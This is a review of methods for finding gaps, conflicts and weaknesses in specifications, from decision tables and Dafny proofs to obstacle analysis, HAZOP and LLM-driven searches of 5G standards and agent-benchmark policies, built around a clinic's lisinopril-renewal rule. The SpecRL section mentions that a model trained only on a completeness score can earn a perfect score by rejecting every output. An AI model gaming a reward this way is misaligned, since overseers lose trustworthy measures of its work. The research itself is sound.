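The paper lets rows overlap as long as the table is consistent, meaning that for any inputs, some output satisfies every row that applies. This suits the clinic better than banning all overlaps. If one row requires a referral and another requires a referral within a week, one referral within a week satisfies both.

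No program can check every table for coverage. Suppose a table's only row is "if P ≠ 0, set y to 0", where P is a polynomial in several integer variables. The table has a gap exactly when P = 0 has an integer solution, and provably no program can decide this for every polynomial. But a solver can always check rules that only compare present values with fixed numbers, as the lisinopril rule does.

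Menghi and colleagues tested their tool on 160 tables, which they generated from four templates because no public collection existed. Their more successful method checks only a limited number of steps ahead. It typically decided within seconds whether a table had gaps, and it found contradictions within three minutes. But when a table had no contradictions, it never confirmed this within two hours in the main experiment. They could also set the number of steps high enough because they had built the tables themselves, whereas an engineer might set it too low and miss a fault. So for rules with memory, a report of no conflicts may only mean that the search stopped before finding any.

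### From prose to a table

Most instructions for agents are written in prose, so someone has to turn them into a table or a logical formula before checking them. Several recent projects use language models for this. The checks then apply to the translation, so they may pass even if the model mistranslated the instructions.

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had language models generate decision tables from legal text. The tables gave the same outcomes as hand-built models in 51–53% of cases. Giving the language model a list of inputs (the facts that matter) and outputs (the possible decisions) helped a great deal. Graus would leave that list to legal experts. At the clinic, someone who knows about blood pressure drugs would have to name the variables, which is the step that went wrong in the lisinopril rule.

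*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways a translation can fail: the model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. It therefore checks that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule and that each formal rule has support in the text. (It calls the first check "coverage", which is a different use of the word.) Both checks compare the translation with the text, so a faithful translation of the lisinopril rule would pass them without mentioning pregnancy.

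Another approach is to translate the formal rule back into words and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses this approach because a rule that names the wrong resource can pass every structural check, as long as the resource exists. A language model judges whether the translation matches the original, and a person reviews every mismatch before the policy takes effect.

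One can also test the translation on examples. Handschuh and colleagues had a model translate the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a formal rule, then ran the rule on six cases the model had not seen. All five attempts ended with a rule that passed, although two needed a correction first. They warn that a rule can pass every test and still be wrong in situations the tests don't cover.

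A solver can also miss a conflict if it checks only whether all the requirements can hold together. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which uses a hemodialysis machine as an example, has a model translate requirements for an SMT solver. The solver tests whether each requirement's condition can ever be true and whether anything could violate the requirement. A requirement that fails either test is probably a mistake. The solver also tests whether all the requirements can hold together, but this is weaker than testing for disjointness. "If the pressure is below 140/90, renew" and "if pregnant, refer" pass because both can be satisfied when the patient isn't pregnant, yet they conflict for a pregnant patient at 128/82. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) comes closer to catching this by computing every outcome that a policy allows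 for a particular query, so a conflict shows up as more than one answer.

Some forks appear only in a sequence of actions, so a table of single requests will not show them. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, checked the airline and retail policies of a benchmark for customer service agents clause by clause, with some help from AI, and found 17 gaps and ambiguities. Under the airline's policy, a customer with a basic economy ticket may not change the flight but may upgrade the cabin, and a customer in a higher cabin may change the flight. Each request on its own has exactly one answer, but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade a customer in order to change her flight. Agents disagreed about this, and when the benchmark's maintainers revised its tasks, they allowed it in one task and refused it in another.

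The retail policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected what agents did. Once an agent has modified an order, its status changes and the software rejects further modifications. A clinic could protect itself similarly if its prescribing software blocked a second renewal while the patient still had refills, regardless of the written rule.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Suppose the clinic closes its three gaps by referring everyone who has no reading on record or who has taken lisinopril for under six months. The table now passes both checks. But the pregnant patient, the patient with the three-year-old reading and the patient who refused the drug all fall in its top row, so the agent still renews their prescriptions.

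A more powerful solver would not change this. The coverage formula includes only time on the drug and blood pressure, so if it is true for every combination of those, it stays true whether or not the patient is pregnant. The same reasoning applies to disjointness, so a condition that no row refers to can never make either check fail. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes security rules for AI agents in executable logic, likewise describes its rules as an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete, and notes that a missing exception can still lead to a wrong decision.

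If the clinic added a column for pregnancy and left the rule unchanged, the table would grow from six rows to twelve and would still pass the check. But one of the new rows would read "at least six months, below 140/90, pregnant: renew", and any clinician who saw it would object. The checker can list that row only after someone has thought to add the column.

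## Checking that a specification rules out wrong behaviour

A table with perfect coverage can still lack strength. The lisinopril table does, because it allows any number of tablets. Software engineers have developed several ways to measure strength because of a weakness in proofs.

In formal verification, a programmer specifies what some code should achieve, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code does so for every permitted input. Much of the recent research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A successful proof shows that the program meets its specification, but this is little evidence that the program is correct if nearly any program would meet the same specification.

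### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has this specification:

> The result is at least *a* and at least *b*.

A correct function meets it, but so does one that returns |*a*| + |*b*|, because that sum can never be smaller than either number. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8, and a verifier would accept it. The programmer can exclude it by adding a second clause:

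> The result equals *a* or *b*.

Both clauses are necessary, since the second alone would allow a function that returns the smaller number. Together they allow exactly one result for any two numbers.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The first version above is weak because, for 3 and 5, it allows 5, 6, 7 and every larger number. A missing clause lets more outputs through, since the program may do anything that the specification doesn't forbid, whereas a missing row in the previous section's decision tables left a case with no prescribed action.

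The definition is stricter than a clinic needs, because it also counts differences that the clinic doesn't care about, such as the day of an appointment.

Silva and colleagues prove that a specification is weak by finding a second program that the verifier also accepts, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One of their example programs should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the correct program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passes verification. They prove that a specification is strong by having the verifier show, using only what the specification guarantees, that two calls with the same input must return equal results.

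They did this for 3,910 Dafny methods that had already passed verification and found that 3,323 of the specifications were weak. Many of these had been labelled "strong". In one benchmark, where the labels came from prompting a language model, 70.2% of the "strong" specifications in single-method files were weak. The other benchmark's labels, which people assigned by hand, were much more accurate, but the proofs still contradicted 20 of the 218, nearly always because a "strong" specification was weak.

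The same thing happens in real systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The original code ensured this anyway, but when the researchers switched off the part that removes duplicate requests, the faulty system still passed verification. A prescribing system with that fault could renew the same prescription twice.

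### Changing the output

One way to measure strength is to replace a correct output with a wrong one and see whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. The specification must accept all of these. The method then swaps in wrong outputs and calculates a completeness score:

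> completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

For inputs 3 and 5, suppose the wrong outputs are 3, 4 and 8. The specification "at least *a* and at least *b*" rejects 3 and 4 but accepts 8, so it scores 2/3. Adding the second clause raises the score to 1. The score depends heavily on the choice of wrong outputs. If they had been 6, 7 and 8, the first version would have scored 0.

Lahiri tried this on specifications that experts had already graded. One, written by GPT-4, was for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to contain no repeats, and the experts labelled it strong. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The specification rejected [6] but accepted [4] alone and [5] alone, because nothing required the result to include all the shared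 elements. It scored 0.6. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed the specification.

The score mostly matched the experts' judgments, with strong specifications above 0.66 and weak ones below it. But Lahiri found at least two more exceptions like this one. In one, which repeats the larger-of-two mistake, a function should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but its specification accepted any number at least that large. The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 problems in the collection, partly because some kinds of specification are hard for verifiers to check even on a single concrete input.

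A clinic could do a rough version of this without a verifier. For a patient who has taken lisinopril for five years and has a blood pressure of 128/82, the correct output might be one renewal for 90 tablets. Staff could list wrong outputs, such as a renewal for 900 tablets or a second prescription when the first still has refills. The rule rejects neither, so it scores 0.

### Training models on the score

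A completeness score can also serve as a reward for training language models to write better specifications. In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a program without its specification and has to write one. It earns 0.05 if its answer contains usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. The remaining 0.50 is scaled by the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

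The running example is a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every element rejects one of four wrong outputs. One that also requires the result to be in the list rejects three of the four. The verifier accepts both specifications, so a reward based on verification alone would not favour the better one.

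On a benchmark of programming contest problems, with eight attempts per program, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's completeness from 21.35% to 27.00% and its share of programs with a verified specification from 11.21% to 16.81%. GPT-5.1, a much larger but now fairly old model, had about the same completeness (26.33%) but produced verified specifications for more programs (22.84%). Even after training, the smaller model's specifications let most wrong outputs through.

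Huang and colleagues also tried training without the reward for verification. A smaller model then reached its highest completeness score, 29.42%, but verified fewer programs than it had before training. This can happen because a specification that rejects every output, including the correct one, gets a perfect completeness score, so the score is meaningful only if the specification also accepts correct behaviour.

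Comparing a specification with a "reference" specification is less informative than counting the wrong outputs it rejects. In one case, a function reported whether a list contained an item with a given name. The reference required that any reported match exist, but did not require the function to report a match whenever there was one. The reference rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model rewarded for writing a specification provably stronger than the reference produced one that rejected 5, and rejecting more would not have increased its reward. The model trained on the completeness score produced one that rejected all 8.

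### Changing the program

An older approach leaves the outputs alone and damages the program. If the proof still goes through, the specification doesn't constrain the damaged part.

This idea came to formal verification from testing, by way of model checking, which examines every possible run of a system with finitely many states. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, credits Hoskote and colleagues with introducing a coverage measure of this kind, which Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi then helped to formalize. "Coverage" has a different meaning here from the one in the previous section. One takes a system that satisfies its specification, flips one value in one state and checks again. If the changed system no longer satisfies the specification, the specification covers that value in that state.

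Low coverage doesn't always mean that the specification is weak. In Chockler's example, the specification is "every request is eventually granted", and the system answers one request with three grants in a row. Removing any single grant leaves two others, so none of them counts as covered, although removing all three would break the specification. Chockler therefore gives each grant a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that grant breaks the specification. Here *k* is 2, because the other two grants must be removed first, so each grant has a responsibility of 1/3.

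Vacuity detection changes the specification instead of the system. Kupferman and Vardi called a pass vacuous if the system would still satisfy the specification with some part of it replaced by the least favourable value. Suppose the clinic adds the rule "if the record shows a pregnancy, refer", but its software never fills in the pregnancy field. The system passes vacuously, because the condition never holds and the system would also satisfy "if the record shows a pregnancy, do the impossible". Engineers at IBM reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes vacuity and coverage as sanity checks on a successful result, and cites a proof by Kupferman that they are closely related.

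For ordinary programs, the usual method is mutation, which makes many small changes and runs the verifier on each altered version, or "mutant". Suppose the larger-of-two function is:

> If *a* ≥ *b*, set the result to *a*. Otherwise, set the result to *b*.

Suppose a program should return the larger of *a* and *b*, but its specification only requires the result to be at least *a* and at least *b*. Changing "set the result to *a*" to "set the result to *a* + 1" produces a mutant that still satisfies the specification, which shows that the specification is too weak. A second clause requiring the result to equal *a* or *b* would reject the mutant.

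*MutDafny* (2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and on average a program's specifications caught 82% of them. Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect what the program does. Of 284 survivors that the researchers examined, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 77 pointed to weak specifications. Silva and colleagues therefore also require an input on which the mutant and the original behave differently.

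Mutants can also guide a model towards stronger specifications. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a language model the altered programs that its specification failed to exclude and ask it to try again. With the resulting specifications, they proved 1,022 of 1,421 properties of open-source C programs, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex.

### Deleting parts of the program

Deletion is a simpler kind of mutation. Fu, Xu and Kim (2025) used it in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* to test specifications that a language model wrote for code in Move, a language for blockchain programs. Their tool deletes a random part of the code and runs the verifier again. One example adds two pairs of numbers, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) give (4, 6). If the specification mentions only the first number of the result, the code still passes verification when the second sum is replaced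 with 0. The tool then shows the model which deletion passed.

In practice, only 66 of 1,071 trials produced any such feedback, and it brought no noticeable improvement. Fu and colleagues conclude that the specifications were already comprehensive, but their other results suggest some caution. The specifications implied only about 82% of the clauses that experts had written for the same functions. Most of the missing clauses described when a function should abort, but the deletion check ran only in the part of the tool that writes clauses about results.

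Deleting parts of the program also fails to reveal the larger-of-two mistake, where the specification requires only that the result be at least *a* and at least *b*. If the result starts at 0, removing either assignment breaks the proof, because 0 isn't always at least *a* and *b*. Every part of the program is therefore needed to meet the specification, even though |*a*| + |*b*| would meet it too.

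### Tracing what a proof uses

Mutation is slow, since the verifier has to check many versions of every function. It can also mislead, because a proof may fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. A mutant might be acceptable but need a slightly different hint to the verifier. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026), in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, avoid both problems by recording which statements the original proof relied on. Their measure of specification quality is:

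> *Q* = statements that some proof depends on / all statements

They count only statements that affect what the program does, such as assignments, function calls and "if" tests. One of their example programs has six such statements. It takes two true/false inputs, *x* and *y*, and assumes they are equal. One "if" sets *a* to 1 when *x* is true and to −1 otherwise, and a second "if" does the same for *b* and *y*.

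- If the specification is "*a* × *b* is positive", the proof depends on all six statements, so *Q* = 1.
- If it is "when *x* is true, *a* × *b* is positive", the proof doesn't need the two assignments of −1, so *Q* = 4/6.
- If it requires only that the program not crash, the proof needs none of them, so *Q* = 0.

To test the analysis, Brugger and colleagues worked out the true dependencies by hand for 18 small programs. Their tool found all of these dependencies but also reported some that weren't real, with an average precision of 83.9% in one verifier and 80.5% in another. So the tool may slightly overstate how much of a program a specification constrains.

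More seriously, a proof can use every statement and still establish very little. The proof that the larger-of-two function returns a value "at least *a* and at least *b*" needs all three of the function's statements, the test and two assignments, so this weak specification gets a perfect score. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that statement coverage is only a proxy for strength, and that a programmer could inflate the score by splitting one assignment into several that depend on each other. The measure is useful for finding code that no specification constrains, but a high score is weak evidence that the specification is tight.

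### Looking for properties the specification doesn't imply

All these measures produce a score or a counterexample, and someone then has to work out what is missing. Goldberg (2020), in *Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties*, proposes a method for digital circuits that produces a candidate for the missing clause directly:

1. Describe the circuit as a logical formula made of many small clauses.
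2. Pick one clause and derive a property of the circuit's inputs and outputs that depends on it.
3. Check whether the specification already implies this property. If so, move on to the next clause.
4. If not, ask whether the property is wanted. An unwanted property means that the circuit has a bug, and a wanted one belongs in the specification.

For the larger-of-two function, this approach could produce "the result equals *a* or *b*", which is true of the program but doesn't follow from "at least *a* and at least *b*". For the clinic's agent, it might produce "every renewal is for 90 tablets". The staff could then say whether they want that rule or it is an accident of how someone wrote the software.

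Deriving a very narrow property, such as what the circuit does on one particular input, can take little computation, but the computation needed can grow exponentially for broader properties. Goldberg also points out that the method can miss a circuit that allows wrong behaviour, since every property it generates is true of the circuit as built.

Step 4 relies on what Goldberg calls an informal specification, which in practice means a designer who can recognize a wrong output. But the designer never sees the properties that step 3 skips. For example, step 3 would skip the property that the clinic's agent renews lisinopril for a pregnant patient who meets both conditions, because the rule already implies it.

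### When the program and the specification share an omission

Most of these scores compare a specification with a program that already exists, so they can't reveal something that both leave out. Huang and colleagues say that they define completeness relative to the program and don't infer any intent that the code lacks. If the clinic's software and its specification both ignore pregnancy, the specification can get a perfect score and the pregnant patient will still get her tablets.

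In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one language model wrote a specification of a clinical trial's entry criteria, and another wrote a program to meet it. When both worked from the same ready-made list of facts, 50 of 52 programs passed verification at the first attempt, and the specifications caught every deliberately introduced error. But any mistake in the list would have ended up in both the specification and the program, so verification would have missed it. When each model had to read the original text, agreement was far lower, at 59.3% even with the same model in both roles.

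The best reply is to bring in evidence from outside the program. Lahiri's output-changing method can already do this because it needs only tests, which people can write before any program exists. But the tests have to be right. In Lahiri's experiment, one test gave the cube of 5 as 25, and a correct specification exposed the mistake by rejecting the test.

In a later article, *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. "Intent formalization" means translating what a user informally wants into conditions a computer can check. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A specification derived from the finished program would confirm whichever reading the programmer chose.

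Language models can write such conditions from a description in ordinary language, so the conditions at least have a source other than the code. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written this way caught only one bug in eight. They are still useful, because some of the bugs they caught had escaped an established tool.

Asking the user has worked better so far, although the evidence comes from small programming problems. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs that give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time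 with it.

The clinic could use the same approach to settle whether a home reading counts as the last recorded pressure, because candidate programs would probably treat home readings differently. It would help less with pregnancy. If every candidate checks only the two facts in the rule, they will all renew the prescription of a pregnant patient who meets it, and the system will have no difference to ask about. Even if it asked a nurse whether a patient with five years on lisinopril and a pressure of 128/82 should get a renewal, she would probably say yes, because nothing in the question would make her think of pregnancy.

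## Finding conditions the specification never mentions

Checks for coverage and strength work on existing material, such as a table, a program or a set of test cases. If none of it mentions pregnancy, somebody has to think of pregnancy first, and nothing in the lisinopril rule suggests it. Reviewers can find vague wording by searching for "recent" or "appropriate", and contradictions by comparing clauses, but a missing condition leaves no word to search for. Dang and colleagues note that an omission becomes concrete only when someone picks the exact situation that exposes it, and the number of possible situations multiplies with every field in a message.

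Missing requirements are one of the major sources of software failure, and many result from poor anticipation of what could go wrong, according to *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde). Some evidence also suggests that omissions are harder to notice than to resolve. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 real cases in which a description of a research method left something essential open. The best of 13 language models, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 9.6% at identifying the defect. When told what the defect was, it proposed a suitable way to resolve it 80.6% of the time. The 9.6% score is strict because the model also had to put the defect in the right category. On a simpler measure of accuracy, dropping that requirement raised the model's score from 16.0% to 40.5%, so it still missed most of the defects.

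Most methods for finding omissions give reviewers a list of questions. Others give the same specification to several people or models and compare how they apply it.

### Asking how each goal could fail

Obstacle analysis is a way of turning a goal into questions about what could go wrong. van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, start from the observation that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. An obstacle is an unwanted but possible condition that stops a goal from being met. Formally, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if:

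- O and the known facts about the world together entail that G is false;
- O doesn't contradict those facts, so it could really happen.

In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Negate the goal.
2. List the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met.
3. Negate each of these conditions to get a candidate obstacle.
4. Check that the obstacle could occur, and repeat the process on it if it is still too general.

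The clearest example comes from a real aircraft incident. Reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The software checks whether the wheels are turning, so the design assumes that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels. The negation of this assumption is a plane that is moving on the runway while its wheels are not turning. Wheels turn only if they are out, nothing is blocking them and the plane is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). Negating each of these three conditions gives an obstacle that would leave the pilot without reverse thrust.

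The clinic can apply the same steps to its own assumption that a good last reading means good blood pressure today. The negation is a patient whose last reading was good but whose blood pressure is high today. The reading is a fair guide to today's pressure only if it is recent, it belongs to this patient, someone took it properly, and the patient is still taking her tablets. Negating the first condition quickly leads to the patient with the three-year-old reading.

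Pregnancy does not come up this way, because a pregnant patient at 128/82 meets a goal that covers only blood pressure. The clinic has to add a goal such as "no renewal harms the patient or her child". A reviewer who asks how a lisinopril renewal could harm someone will look up the drug's dangers and find the boxed warning about pregnancy. Asking "what are the contraindications?" is less useful, because it would lead her to the contraindications section of the US label, which leaves pregnancy out.

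For the patient who phoned to refuse the drug, the relevant goal is that everyone who gets tablets wants them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider it too ideal to assume that a person who requests something will still want it when it becomes available, because people change their minds. The clinic makes the same assumption about a renewal request from the pharmacy.

So obstacle analysis requires the clinic to list its goals rather than every condition that might matter, which is probably easier. A manager who has never heard of the danger in pregnancy can still say that renewals shouldn't hurt anyone or go to people who don't want them. But if she forgets a goal, the method won't supply it.

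A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is guaranteed whenever none of them occurs. The clinic could use such a set, but any proof that a set is complete relies on what the analysts believe about the world. The three runway obstacles form a complete set only if wheels always turn when they are out and unblocked and the plane isn't aquaplaning. If the analysts wrongly believe this, they can prove their list complete and still have missed an obstacle. Similarly, a team that didn't know lisinopril can harm a fetus could "prove" its list of harms complete without including pregnancy.

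The formal procedure is a lot of work for a clinic, and van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide rules of thumb. If an agent has to rely on some piece of information, they suggest asking whether that information could be:

- unavailable, or available too late;
- wrong when someone provided it, or corrupted since;
- out of date;
- about a different person or thing;
- a different value, or in a different unit, from the one the agent takes it to be.

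For "last recorded blood pressure", this short list covers a patient with no reading, an old reading and a reading filed under the wrong patient. These rules are easier to use than the logic, but they are less accurate and can't show that a list is complete.

The main trial of the method used London's computerized ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice, in October and November 1992. The analysis found the problems that occurred in those failures and many others that could have occurred but did not. This is weak evidence that the method can predict problems, though, because the researchers reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into the failures.

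Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend an exhaustive search for obstacles to safety goals and a shorter one for goals that matter less. The clinic can deal with some obstacles without writing a new condition for each. For example, it could have the agent text each patient before a renewal to ask whether she still wants the drug, which would catch refusals that nobody had written down.

### Guide words

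A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from a system's design instead of its goals. Engineers developed the technique for plants that process fluids and other materials, and it has since spread to software and procedures. Under the international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team of specialists from different disciplines divides a system into parts and lists each part's essential properties. The team then applies a fixed set of "guide words" to each property and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen, what would cause it and what would follow.

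The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For timing and order there are also "early", "late", "before" and "after". A part can be a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract, so there is no difficulty in applying the method to a clinical rule. Here are some results for the lisinopril rule's renewal clause:

| Property | Guide word | Deviation |
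|---|---|---|
| Last recorded pressure | Early | Someone took the reading three years ago. |
| Last recorded pressure | Other than | The reading belongs to another patient, or comes from a cuff at home. |
| Time on lisinopril | Part of | The patient took the drug for only some of the last six months. |
| The patient | As well as | She is also pregnant, or also takes a drug that interacts with lisinopril. |
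| The request | No | She never asked for a renewal and doesn't want one. |
| The renewal | More | She receives a second supply on top of the first. |
| The renewal | Late | Her tablets ran out last week. |

All three patients appear in the table, but anyone who already knows about them can fill it in easily. The guide word "as well as" only prompts the team to ask what else could be true of the patient. A pharmacist or midwife would probably answer "pregnant" within a minute, but a team of software engineers might talk about duplicate records. IEC says that the study relies on the participants' skills and experience, and that guide words are meant to stimulate imaginative thinking.

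The table also has a row for "the patient" only because somebody chose to include her. If the team had listed just the two facts in the rule, time on the drug and blood pressure, the guide words would have led it to consider old readings, missing readings and interrupted treatment, but not pregnancy. IEC requires the properties to cover every aspect of what the designers intended, but admits that choosing them is partly subjective. It also warns that most written statements of intent describe only basic functions under normal conditions, so the team has to add foreseeable abnormal conditions itself.

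With eleven guide words and five properties, the clinic would have 55 combinations to consider. Many would make no sense ("reverse time on lisinopril"), and the study leader normally picks the useful ones beforehand. An afternoon is probably enough for a two-sentence rule, but for a policy that runs to dozens of pages, it would help to generate the questions with a machine.

### A structured search by a language model

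SpecLens, which Dang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model to look for omissions in 5G standards. The standards define each message's format in a formal notation but explain in prose how equipment should handle the message. The notation permits far more combinations of messages and circumstances than the prose covers.

Just asking a model what a standard leaves out works poorly, because models tend to repeat one kind of finding, such as "this field is optional and the text doesn't say what happens without it". SpecLens therefore uses the state-machine view to ask about four places where the standard could be silent. The clinic's rule has examples of each:

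- **Trigger:** does a rule apply here at all? The clinic hasn't settled whether the renewal clause applies if the patient still has refills.
- **Effect:** what exactly happens when it applies? "Refer" leaves open whether the patient gets tablets in the meantime.
- **Ordering:** which of two events comes first? A new reading of 150/95 might arrive while the agent is processing a renewal.
- **Eventuality:** does something have to happen in the end? A clinician might never answer the referral.

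These four cover everything in the model, because any run of a state machine is a sequence of steps, each with a trigger and an effect. But they cover only what this kind of state machine can express. It doesn't represent how long something takes, so it can't show the age of a blood pressure reading unless someone adds a state such as "reading out of date".

SpecLens works in six stages:

1. It gathers the passages of the standard that bear on one procedure, including the clauses they refer to.
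2. It asks the language model for omissions, using separate prompts for single steps (trigger and effect) and for sequences (ordering and eventuality). For each finding, the model must cite the text and describe a sequence of events that leads to the case.
3. The model decides whether the finding is a gap or a fork.
4. The model lists two to four behaviours that the text would allow. An ordinary program compares them and drops the finding if they all come to the same thing.
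5. For the remaining findings, SpecLens designs a test that can run on real software.
6. It repeats the search until two runs in a row consist of at least 80% duplicates. The model doesn't see its earlier findings, because they would steer it towards more of the same.

Dang and colleagues ran this on 36 procedures from six protocols. With a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, it produced 197 findings, and 185 of them held up. A code review confirmed 40 by showing that two 5G systems handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the standard, and both accepted 145. They agreed on only two outright false alarms.

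They also tested findings from three models by running the two systems, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, and the two behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 of these, the systems took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In one case, a command tells a base station to close some of a phone's data sessions. The standard doesn't specify what to do if the command lists a session that is no longer active, which happens routinely in live networks. OpenAirInterface skips the inactive session and closes the others. srsRAN rejects the whole command and cuts the phone's entire connection, so an attacker who could insert one false session number could disconnect the phone.

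Of the 145 findings that both experts accepted, 95 concerned the effect of a step: what state the system ends up in, what it sends and what it cleans up. This suggests that writers of specifications should check first that they have described these effects. The clinic could start by spelling out what "renew" and "refer" involve.

### Does a stronger model need the structure?

Dang and colleagues tried the simpler method of giving the whole document to the best available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could write scripts and organize the work as they liked. The two models produced 530 findings, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. Another 185 mistook a freedom that the standard grants on purpose for an oversight. In one finding, a model reported that a decision was unspecified while quoting the clause that leaves it to the network operator.

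The unaided models also missed some of what SpecLens found. The researchers checked Claude Opus 5's output for 36 SpecLens findings from four procedures. It contained 14 in full, and the other 22 were absent or too vague for a reviewer to use.

This is decent evidence for the structure, but it doesn't show that SpecLens finds most omissions, because nobody has a full list to compare with. When the researchers ran SpecLens with models from three companies, only 5–17% of the gaps turned up with all three, so any single run probably misses many. 244 genuine findings is also a lot. If a nurse can reject a bad suggestion in ten seconds, the clinic may be happy to read a long, messy list from a strong model, and lists from newer models may need less sorting.

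A more serious problem for the clinic is that SpecLens looks for cases where the text doesn't determine what happens next. The lisinopril rule does determine what happens to the pregnant patient, so her case doesn't count as a problem under this definition. The stale session number was easier to find because the message format already had a field for session numbers, and the search could test an unusual value in it.

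The clinic could apply that idea by starting from the fields in its patient records instead of the variables in its rule. For each field, a model or a nurse would ask whether any value should change the decision. Pregnancy status and the date of each reading have their own fields in most systems, so both would come up. The refusal would be harder to find because it is in a free-text note, and a "notes" field could contain anything.

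### An audit of two customer service policies

Agents given the same incomplete specification may fill the gaps differently, so a reviewer can look for differences in what they do. Cao combined this method with a clause-by-clause reading in the audit of airline and retail policies mentioned earlier. Those policies come from τ²-bench, a benchmark that compares each agent's actions with one approved answer per task.

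The reading came first. Cao put four questions to each clause:

- **Scope:** does it cover this situation at all?
- **Boundary:** does it deal with edge cases, such as a customer who declines an offer?
- **Composition:** is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- **Assumption:** does it depend on something that nobody wrote down?

The problems, which Cao calls loopholes, fall into five kinds:

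| Kind | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|
| Scope gap | Customers may not change a basic economy flight, but the policy doesn't say whether they may cancel it and book another. |
| Silence on an edge case | The policy doesn't say whether a change that costs nothing still needs a payment method. |
| Unstated precondition | The customer must pay any price difference, but the policy doesn't say what happens if she declines. |
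| Unclear combination | Upgrading a ticket and changing a flight are each clear, but not one after the other. |
| Conflicting clauses | It is unclear whether insurance affects the right to cancel or only the refund. |

Fifteen of the 17 loopholes are in the airline policy. None is of the last kind, because the only candidate was a task whose approved answer was wrong on any reading of the policy.

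Three models then attempted every task four times. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a loophole, and agents succeeded in 37% of attempts at those, compared with 51% for the other tasks. Most of the difference came from GPT-5, which dropped from 64.5% to 32.1%, while the other two models lost about five points each. Seven tasks are too few to say much about particular models. Some "failures" came from reasonable readings that differed from the approved one, so the scores partly measure whether an agent guessed the intended reading.

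Sometimes the same model applied a policy differently across attempts. In a task where cancelling and rebooking came up, GPT-5 responded in one attempt that the policy did not allow it to cancel the reservation. In another, it applied the same conditions only to refunds.

Reading the clauses revealed all 17 loopholes, but the agents' behaviour confirmed only five. In the airline policy, the others went unconfirmed mostly because no task raised them. One example is the customer who declines to pay, who is also the closest match to the clinic's third patient. Comparing agents would not have revealed her case, because no agent had to deal with it.

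Software can also hide an omission, as it did with the two loopholes in the retail policy. Cao counted 32 policy checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools, and according to the airline policy, the software doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that omissions cause trouble when a policy is too complicated for the tools to enforce. That seems plausible, but the airline policy was both more complicated and less well enforced, so two policies aren't enough to tell which factor matters more. A clinic that relied on its software in this way would need to reread its rule whenever the software changed.

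### Stress-testing a model specification

AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, whose many general principles can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in such documents on a much larger scale. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

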